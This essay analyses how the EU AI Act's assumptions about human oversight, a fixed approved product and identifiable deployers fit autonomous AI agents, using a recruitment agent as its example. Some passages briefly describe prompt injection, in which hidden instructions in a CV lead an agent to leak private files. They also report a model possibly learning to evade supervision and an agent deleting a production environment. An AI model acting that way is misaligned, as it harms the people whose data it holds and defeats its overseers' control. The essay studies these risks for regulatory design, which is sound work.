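# Which assumptions in AI law fail as autonomous agents spread, and how the rules can be redrafted

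## What AI laws assume and what agents change

Artificial intelligence law is the body of rules that governs who may build and use AI systems, and on what conditions. The broadest statute is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws aimed at the largest AI developers. The EU Act mostly assumes a product that takes in data and returns a score, a label or a passage of text, which a person then uses. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions using outside tools, such as email or a payment service, with little human approval along the way.

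### An ordinary task, step by step

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment among the common uses of agents, along with refunds, invoices and software development. Suppose an employer needs a warehouse manager and gives an agent one instruction, to find five people to interview. The agent breaks the instruction into smaller jobs and puts them in order. It opens the applicant database, reads 300 CVs, compares each with the job description and ranks them. One candidate's dates don't add up, so the agent writes to ask, waits for the reply and adjusts the ranking. It checks the managers' calendars, books Thursday because Tuesday is full, and sends five invitations and 295 rejections.

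A chatbot given the same CVs would return a ranked list, and applicants would hear nothing until a person read it and wrote to them. Nannini and colleagues define an agent by five traits, all present in the example: it plans, calls outside tools, takes intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things in the world, and revises its plan based on the results. They treat the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Autonomy comes in degrees, and an employer could require the same agent to get approval before sending each email.

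*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a real trial of this kind. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with control over stock and prices. After a month the machine had lost money. Claude had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It had also offered to deliver goods in person. A later run with better models went much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same set-up lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the losses are a poor guide to what agents can do now. They still matter for the law because they built up over weeks of small actions, many of them harmless on their own, and no single output was at fault.

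### How the EU AI Act divides the field

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and it mainly regulates systems. A model is the trained network, such as a large language model. A system, such as the recruitment agent, is the product built on a model, with its interface, tools and instructions.

Duties then depend on a company's role. A provider develops a model or system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If a software firm sells the recruitment agent and runs it on an AI laboratory's model, the laboratory is the model's provider, the software firm is the system's provider, and the employer is the deployer.

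For systems, how strict those duties are depends on the use. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine. The next tier is high-risk systems. These are systems in uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as credit and recruitment (the Commission's example is software that sorts CVs), and AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates. Before they sell a high-risk system, providers must show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. Most other systems face light duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

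Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. An agent sold as a recruitment tool is high-risk, while a general office assistant with the same model and the same access to email starts outside the high-risk list. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used enough computation, and providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

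### When the laws take effect

| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | EU AI Act | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| January 2026 | California SB 53 | Duties of frontier developers |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Enforcement against model providers; transparency duties |
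| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Duties of large frontier developers |
| January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | Duties of large frontier developers |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Model providers in Europe thus had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, as well as those inside very large online platforms, according to EUbusiness'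 *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most other systems.

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 too. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities did not yet exist. Under the same law, a high-risk system already on the market when its new date arrives comes under the Act's high-risk regime only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A firm that starts selling its recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the regime for years. Its lawyers will have to decide whether new tools or a new underlying model would count as a significant change of design.

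The American state laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, not to companies that only use an agent. New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California allows 15 days for such reports and adds protection for whistleblowers. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

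### Whether the Act covers agents at all

None of the Act's duties mentions agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that legislators left the word out deliberately, choosing a functional definition so that they would not have to rewrite it each time the technology changed. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". In their reading, autonomy covers both agents that ask before every action and agents that never ask, adaptiveness covers memory and adjustment to feedback, and influence on environments covers emails, payments and database entries. In its published answer to the question *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission also states that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI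 agents", though it calls its thinking "only preliminary".

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was less sure. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports his warning that the definition may not capture what agents do autonomously. The wording gives him some support, since the outputs it names are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and a bank transfer is not quite any of these. But the words "such as" before the list leave it open to other outputs, and a transfer at least carries out a decision. The 2026 amending law also weakens the doubt by adding a catalogue of types of AI system, for use in licensing the bodies that certify them, which lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. The entry is a classification code and creates no duties for agents, but it would make little sense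 if agents fell outside the definition.

Gardhouse and colleagues also do not dispute that the Act covers agents, but they call it "ill-suited" to them. For example, the Act's performance measures include accuracy, which presupposes a right answer to compare against, but an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention has no single right answer. Nannini and colleagues reply, in effect, that the framework already addresses the risks in principle but still needs detailed standards. Yet they too conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act. The two papers therefore differ mainly over the remedy. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change course, while Nannini and colleagues tell providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the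 people it affects.

I would call coverage close to settled and fit wide open.

EU lawmakers have already had to adapt their AI rules once. The Commission's 2021 draft, whose definitions are preserved in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified systems by intended purpose, but a model that can write code, draft letters and mark essays has no single purpose. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, lawmakers added a chapter on models. They kept the basic structure of the rules for systems, and those older rules will bind recruitment agents from December 2027.

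### Four assumptions

Gardhouse and colleagues identify three unstated assumptions in the Act: that a system's boundary can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides clearly among human actors. Comparing these with the Act's articles, and adding the assumption behind its rule on training computation, gives four.

One assumption is that a person oversees the system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. If the recruitment agent sends its 295 rejections within a minute, the overseer can only read them afterwards.

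The law also assumes that a system stays the same after approval. Article 43 requires a "new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification", meaning a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. This works well when changes arrive as new versions. But an agent that keeps notes on past hires may start to rank applicants differently with no new version, and without the software firm knowing.

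Article 3 defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", which presupposes one identifiable organisation behind each use. In a version of the recruitment example with three companies, the employer's agent asks a recruitment agency's agent for a shortlist, and the agency's agent asks a job board's agent for candidates. The job board's agent filters out people with long gaps in their employment. The agency's agent favours those who reply fastest, and the employer's agent takes the top five. An applicant who spent a year on sick leave never reaches the employer. Each company uses only its own system under its authority, so none is the deployer of the whole chain that produced the rejection.

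The last assumption is that a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, indicates what it can do. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes a fixed threshold. California and New York use similar thresholds. But what an agent can do also depends on its tools, its permissions and how long it may run, none of which training compute measures. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and in its answer on agents, it names autonomy and tool use as grounds that can be decisive.

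The drafters anticipated some of this. Their definition of foreseeable misuse mentions interaction with "other AI systems", and Article 43 exempts changes that the provider of a learning system determined in advance. So the assumptions have some flexibility before they fail, and how much depends on the rule.

### What counts as failure

A legal rule can fail in four ways, and the remedy depends on which.

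- It misses what it was written for. A compute threshold fails like this when a dangerous model comes in below it.
- Companies meet it only on paper. The employer appoints an overseer, who approves rejections by the hundred without opening a CV.
- Nobody can meet it. Article 14 calls for a "stop" function that brings a system to a safe state, but Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that an agent which has already placed orders or executed transactions may have no such state to return to.
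- It has no one who can be held to it. The sick applicant's rejection is a case of this, if each of the three companies can truthfully answer that the decision was not its own.

Widening a rule's scope helps with a miss and does nothing for a duty that nobody can perform.

Which assumption fails first depends on whether documented events already contradict it and whether other rules stop working without it. For now, the evidence must come from events rather than court rulings, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. For example, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and set off a 13-hour regional outage. The effect on other rules matters because a plainly false assumption can do little damage if few other duties depend on it. Article 14, for instance, relies in part on oversight measures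 that the deployer carries out, so no one performs those measures where no deployer can be identified.

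## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system (the software firm in the recruitment example) must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer (the employer) must assign people to do so. The Act sets out the provider's duties in detail but covers the deployer's only briefly, even though agents make the deployer's duties the harder ones to fulfil.

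### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 71 predicts success in the job or only gives a place in the ranking;
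- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

All five make sense for a program that only scores CVs. The recruiter sees the 71, remembers that the program marks down career gaps, reads the CV and phones the applicant anyway. Nothing happens to the applicant until the recruiter decides. The passage on automation bias mentions in particular systems that supply "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which fits this program but fits the recruitment agent badly, because the agent sends the rejection itself.

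The list also covers only what the overseer must be able to do, and does not require them to do it. Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. The drafters could also have required approval before action in recruitment or credit, but did not.

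A company also can't avoid these rules by adding a person. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give human involvement no weight in deciding whether a system is high-risk, and treat oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

### The deployer's thinner duties

Article 26, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must monitor the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

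These rules don't specify how many overseers the employer needs, how long they should spend on each decision, or whether anyone must review a decision before it takes effect. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". One trained HR manager with a login to the agent's dashboard could arguably satisfy the duty to assign oversight, even if the agent rejects thousands of people a week.

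Article 14(3) lets the provider choose oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and deployers must follow the instructions for use. The software firm could therefore require in its instructions that a person approve every rejection, and an employer that skipped the step would break the law. But the strength of the duty then depends on what the firm demands of its customers, and a firm selling a labour-saving product has little reason to demand much.

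The supporting rules don't fill the gap. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires some deployers to describe in writing, before first use, how they will oversee the system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers.

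Technical standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into requirements engineers can follow. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is again mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Public comment on it closed only on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Standards bodies were still working out how to check compliance when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared.

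### Speed and volume

Suppose the recruitment agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The reviewer gets through 120 in the hour, or 20 percent, and the other 480 go unread. With A actions an hour, t seconds per check and R reviewers, the share that people can check is

share checked = (3,600 × R) ÷ (A × t), up to a maximum of 100 percent.

| Actions per hour | Seconds per check | Reviewers | Share checked |
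|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 1 | 20% |
| 600 | 120 | 1 | 5% |
| 600 | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| 600 | 30 | 5 | 100% |
| 6,000 | 30 | 1 | 2% |
| 60 | 30 | 1 | 100%, in half the reviewer's time |

Six seconds is too short to read a CV, so the reviewer in the third row is only clicking a button. Five reviewers could do the job properly, but the employer would then be paying five people to monitor a program it bought to save them time. One person can easily keep up with the slow agent in the last row, so Article 14 becomes difficult to apply only when an agent acts faster than a person can read.

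Reviewing the 295 rejections from the earlier example would take one person almost two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, and nearly ten hours at two minutes each. That is feasible if the letters are held for review, but if they go out within a minute, the reviewer is auditing rejections that have already been sent.

Partial checking still has some value. If the reviewer checks a random 20 percent of an agent's actions and the agent makes the same mistake ten times, the chance that the sample includes at least one instance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A mistake that happens once has a 20 percent chance of being sampled. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated mistakes, though usually after they have done some damage, and poor at stopping a single serious one. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a mistake on seeing it.

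The volume of work that people must review has already become a problem at Anthropic, which builds agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and that human review of code had become the bottleneck.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The power to override an output assumes that someone can intervene before it takes effect. Once an agent has sent an email to an outsider or moved money, an overseer who disagrees can only try to repair the result. An employer can withdraw a mistaken rejection, for example, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. Nannini and colleagues consider review after the fact structurally insufficient for emails to outsiders, payments and changes to live databases wherever it would leave an unacceptable risk.

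Such actions may be fairly rare. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied how people use its agents. According to a blog post on the study, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), only 0.8 percent of the tool calls (uses of an outside tool) that agents made through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. At 600 actions an hour, that is about five irreversible actions, and a reviewer could approve all five beforehand in under three minutes.

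That average combines very different kinds of work, though. About half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The recruitment agent's work is harder to undo. If it opens a CV, records a score and sends a letter for each of 300 applicants, a third of its 900 actions reach somebody outside the company.

### Stopping without a safe state

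Stop buttons come from machinery, where cutting the power to a press usually leaves it harmless. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent may have no safe state left to return to, and this also applies when a task is only half done. If the overseer halts the recruitment agent after 140 rejections, the other 155 unsuccessful applicants will have heard nothing, and the calendar will hold five interviews that the candidates have not been invited to. Whether stopping is safer than letting the agent finish depends on what was going wrong.

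Nannini and colleagues suggest stopping only part of the task. The overseer would block the step that looks wrong, and any work that does not depend on it would continue. In the recruitment example, the rejections would stop and the five interviews would go ahead. To offer this, the provider has to record which steps depend on which, and that is much more work than adding a stop button.

Stopping an agent also may not stop work it has already handed to others. If the employer stops its own agent, the agency's agent may keep contacting candidates. The law firm Bristows points out that when several agents pass tasks along a chain, no person sees the intermediate steps that the Act assumes someone will review.

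### What people do with approval requests

Most of the measured evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's February 2026 study covered all interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). New users switched approval off completely in roughly 20 percent of sessions. The share rose above 40 percent as users gained experience, according to a summary on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page. Anthropic interprets the rise as growing trust, but adds that some users may be adjusting a cautious default to their preferences.

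Users who leave an agent's permission requests switched on approve most of them. The newsletter writer mvidmar traced a figure of 93 percent approved to a post by Anthropic's engineers, and found a figure of 97 percent circulating in the press. Neither figure proves carelessness, because if 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user approves 93. To distinguish careful approval from habit, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among the harmless ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve.

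More encouragingly, the same study found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, even though they approve fewer actions individually. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which is close to what Article 14 means by monitoring and stopping. But they now depend on the agent to ask at the right time, and Anthropic concedes that "Claude may not be stopping at the right moments".

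Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models appear more cautious. gu-log reports that 73 percent of their tool calls had some form of human involvement and 80 percent had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. However, "some form of human involvement" could include a person who approves everything without reading it.

It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to recruitment. Programmers can run tests that expose many of an agent's mistakes within minutes, but recruiters have no test that would show them the agent has rejected the wrong person. The figures for Claude Code therefore probably overstate how well human oversight would work in high-risk uses.

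Constant approving may also wear people down. In *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, the adviser Neely (2026) discusses a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that calls this approval fatigue. Neely also quotes Marek Kowalkiewicz, a writer on supervising agents, who says that after about twenty requests "you just approve", though that number is an impression rather than a measurement. This matters for enforcement because, as Neely points out, a control that depends on sustained attention can decay without any trace in a compliance report.

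The same comment cites Anthropic's figures on its own workforce. Over six months, the share of agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10 to 22 percent. Neely warns that one company's internal data is a weak basis for a general rule.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measurements to help the public follow AI development and includes a snapshot of the company's own. They cover how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems, the share of AI research that AI itself performs, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers, with access like that of its internal risk teams. Until they do, the company is assessing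 itself. Even so, a measure of whether people can intervene is more informative about oversight than an approval rate, and Article 26 does not require deployers to produce anything similar.

Better monitoring tools may not make up for tired reviewers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening.

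### How Article 14 fails

With agents, the most likely failure is that companies comply on paper without overseeing the agent effectively. The software firm can document its approval screen, and the employer can document that its overseer is trained, even if that person approves actions too quickly to review them. To find the problem, a regulator would have to examine how long the overseer spent on each decision, and the Act sets no minimum time.

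Complying with Article 14 is impossible for fewer agents than it first seems. Gardhouse and colleagues judge the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people, and they are right about agents that act instantly and irreversibly. But the five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can make risky actions wait for approval. Compliance becomes impossible only if the provider refuses to build in that pause. The Act would then keep the agent off the market for high-risk uses, which may be the right result.

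In a passage of the February study quoted by the online wiki jc-aiwiki, Anthropic argues that making humans approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in light rules, but the arithmetic above supports its argument, and Article 14 does not require approval of every action. The proposals that follow try to make oversight effective without requiring such approval.

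### Oversight before the action

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent loses the independence that made it useful if a person reviews each action. But if the person reviews only overall patterns, harm that builds up from many small actions is discovered too late. Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and declines requests, dozens of them an hour.

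They propose doing most of the oversight before the agent starts. The user writes a "normative agenda" of rules, limits and values, along with conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. The agent then plans and acts within that agenda. Afterwards, the user inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda for the next round. People review individual actions only when those actions meet the hand-back conditions.

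The proposal borrows from research on automated machinery. Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues argue that monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts and odd events start to look familiar. They therefore shift effort from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards.

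Managers already supervise staff in much this way, but a new employee picks up many things that nobody writes down, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. An agent offers no reliable equivalent, so the user has to spell out the wider purpose. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a recruitment agent could read every date on a CV correctly and still work against the employer's policy on sick leave.

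Under the proposal, the user would also owe an explanation for what the agent does, even when the user is not at fault, because the user had the chance to take precautions. This duty is moral and creates no legal liability.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach fits Article 14, which gives them some support because it accepts safeguards that the provider builds in before sale. But whoever knows the organisation's commitments should write the agenda. That is usually the deployer, and Article 26 doesn't require deployers to write one. Inspection is also slow, since checking one hour's log of 600 actions takes five hours at 30 seconds an entry. The paper is a philosophical argument with no experiment behind it, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda may give people an illusion of control.

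Bristows offers a more practical version, in which routine actions run automatically and are logged, more significant ones go to a named approver, and the most serious need sign-off or are blocked. The controls sit outside the model, so the agent cannot skip them. One reason to put them there, according to Nannini and colleagues, is that a model may have learned to evade supervision, from its training data or because training rewarded it, and an instruction in its prompt won't reliably prevent that. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

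### Limits on what an agent may combine

Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents on 18 February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that it adopted a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should combine at most two of the following: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous action that affects individuals.

A stranger can hide an instruction in a document, and an agent that reads the document may follow it. If the same agent can also see private files and send email, the stranger may be able to obtain those files. The recruitment agent has this combination of abilities because it reads CVs from strangers, holds personal information and sends rejections.

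The employer could fix this by having a person release the letters, but that would bring back the two and a half hours of reading. It could instead have one agent read the CVs and pass only a score and a reference number to a second agent, which would send the letters without ever opening a CV. This guards against instructions hidden in the CVs but doesn't fix a poor scoring method.

The guidance interprets data protection law, so it can cover an office assistant that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, and it can apply before December 2027. But it applies to one agent at a time, so three companies' agents could each follow the rule while the chain they form does all three things. It also does little to prevent ordinary mistakes, because an agent that reads only trusted files can still delete the wrong one.

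### Pre-set limits in algorithmic trading

Trading programs posed the speed problem before AI agents did. They can place orders far faster than anyone can approve them, and EU law does not require a person to approve each one. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which sets the detailed rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires automatic checks on each order before it reaches the market. Firms must set price limits, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages they send to a trading venue.

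Firms must also cap how many times a strategy can run in succession. When a program reaches the cap, it shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff monitor trading in real time, with alerts that must arrive within five seconds of the event. Each firm also needs a "kill" function that immediately cancels its unexecuted orders. The function does not undo completed trades, so the limits have to take effect before a trade executes.

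The cap on repeated runs would suit the recruitment agent well. The agent could stop after every 20 rejections until a recruiter has read five of them, chosen at random. For 295 letters, the recruiter would read 75 over 15 pauses, which takes about 38 minutes at 30 seconds a letter. If a fault spoils two letters in every 20, the recruiter has a 45 percent chance of seeing a bad one in the first batch and a 95 percent chance by the fifth. If each batch is held until the recruiter has read the sample, most of the 295 letters are still unsent when the recruiter finds the fault.

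Trading is easier to oversee in some respects. An overseer can see when a price is far out of line, but an unfair rejection of a job applicant looks like any other. Exchanges can also suspend trading for everyone, and no comparable body could pause recruitment.

Article 26(5) of the AI Act already lets banks and other financial institutions meet their duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules of financial services law. Ordinary employers have no such rules to follow. Unless the provider's instructions call for a cap, Article 26 lets the employer decide whether to set one.

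## Approval of a fixed product under the EU AI Act

A recruitment agent that its provider tested in January may behave differently by June, even if the provider has released no update. Much like product safety law for toys and pressure vessels, the EU AI Act requires the provider to assess the system before sale, for a stated purpose, and again only after a substantial modification.

### One assessment for one stated purpose

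Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider states this purpose in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, and checks the system against the high-risk requirements for that purpose. For recruitment systems, Article 43 leaves this check to the provider, with no outside certifier. Approval therefore consists of a file that the provider compiles and signs, and that a national authority may later ask to see.

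Stated purposes can be narrow. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications, which the vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to decide which existing staff to promote, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr concludes that these changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its advertised jobs, or only lowers the shortlist cut-off.

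*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's foundational flaw, because an agent works out its steps as it goes and its developer cannot foresee them. But an agent's purpose can stay the same while its steps vary. The recruitment agent is still selecting applicants, as the firm sold it to do, whichever calendar it opens first. Osmond and Jego also weaken their objection by arguing, against the UK data regulator, that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purpose. The objection is stronger for agents sold without any particular job.

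### When a disclaimer is not enough

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) would make it harder for a general office assistant to avoid being classified as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

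Prohibiting a use in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's other material contradicts the prohibition. Suppose a firm's terms forbid using its assistant for hiring, but its website shows a customer shortlisting applicants with it. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk. To avoid that classification, the firm would have to remove the example and state the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. Staff who then used the assistant for hiring would be acting outside its intended purpose.

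The draft is unclear about agents that enter a high-risk area by themselves. If a manager asks an AI assistant to clear the backlog in the jobs inbox, it may decide to rank the applicants. Schnurr points out that nobody has deliberately deployed the assistant for recruitment here, and that the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose is not well suited to such cases.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission's page still describes its guidelines on high-risk classification as a draft. Businesses had until 23 July to comment, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret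 the Act authoritatively.

### What reopens the assessment

After an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose, the provider must assess the system again as if it were new, even if the same customer keeps using it.

Article 3(23) covers changes as a result of which compliance "is affected", but does not specify how large the effect must be. The Act's explanatory note, given on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Read literally, the note would cover many routine updates.

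The Commission's handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, sets a stricter test for when a software update creates a new product. The update must alter the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, and it must change the hazard or raise the risk. Someone must then supply the updated product or put it into service. Manufacturers can skip tests on parts the update does not affect, so a second assessment should cost less than the first.

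Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test works for separate updates but poorly for agents. When an agent changes by accumulating memories, the changes have no release date, and the agent may never leave the customer's computers, so it is unclear when anyone supplies it again. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

*Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but these had not been issued by June 2026, according to Schnurr. Schnurr suggests that they include lists of changes that do and do not qualify, like the lists that already exist for medical software.

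### Four changes without a new version

The recruitment agent's notes on past hires might gradually push applicants with career gaps down the ranking, without any change to the model or code. According to Nannini and colleagues, the assessed design includes adaptation that the provider foresaw, tested and documented, such as learning within one session. Retraining the model on data from its use may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. Notes that build up across sessions and slowly shift the agent's behaviour are the hardest to classify.

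Article 3(23) does not require that a person made the change. If the notes make the agent unfair to people who have been ill, they probably meet the test, unless the software firm planned for them. But nobody is well placed to notice. The software firm may have no access to notes on the employer's computers, and the employer sees only a shortlist of five plausible candidates. If a fifth of shortlisted applicants normally have career gaps, about 33 percent of shortlists of five will include none by chance (0.8⁵), so one such list does not show that the agent is unfair. Combining results from many customers may not help much, because each customer's notes can push the ranking in a different direction.

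Connecting a new tool is a deliberate act, so at least one person knows about it. Schnurr lists external tools and extra data sources among the changes that can affect compliance. If the employer links the agent to a service that scores video interviews, and the software firm assessed the agent without video analysis, the link is probably a substantial modification, and the employer would take over the provider's duties. The employer may not realise this. The software firm may never hear of the change either, because the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. The company behind a tool can also change it without the employer or the software firm altering the agent, for example if the video service begins to score accents as well as answers.

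An employer may be able to widen an agent's permissions with one click, for example by switching off the approval step for rejections. The agent does the same work as before, but no person sees the letters before they are sent. The legal result depends on which settings the software firm assessed. If the firm assessed the agent with approval switched off, the employer has only chosen a setting. If it assessed the agent only with approval on, the change affects compliance with Article 14 on human oversight and probably counts as a substantial modification. The administrator knows what changed but has little reason to connect it with a conformity assessment. Such changes are probably common, since users of Claude Code switch approval off more often as they gain experience.

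A new underlying model can change everything the agent does at once. In another version of Schnurr's retail example, the vendor installs a newer model that significantly alters the tool's accuracy. This is a substantial modification only if the original assessment did not provide for it. The software firm knows when it replaces the model itself, but if the AI laboratory updates a model without changing its name, the firm may find out only when results change, and the employer may never find out. Under the Blue Guide, an update that reduces risk without creating a new hazard would not count as a substantial modification, but the wording of Article 3(23) has no such exception.

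### Declaring accuracy for open-ended tasks

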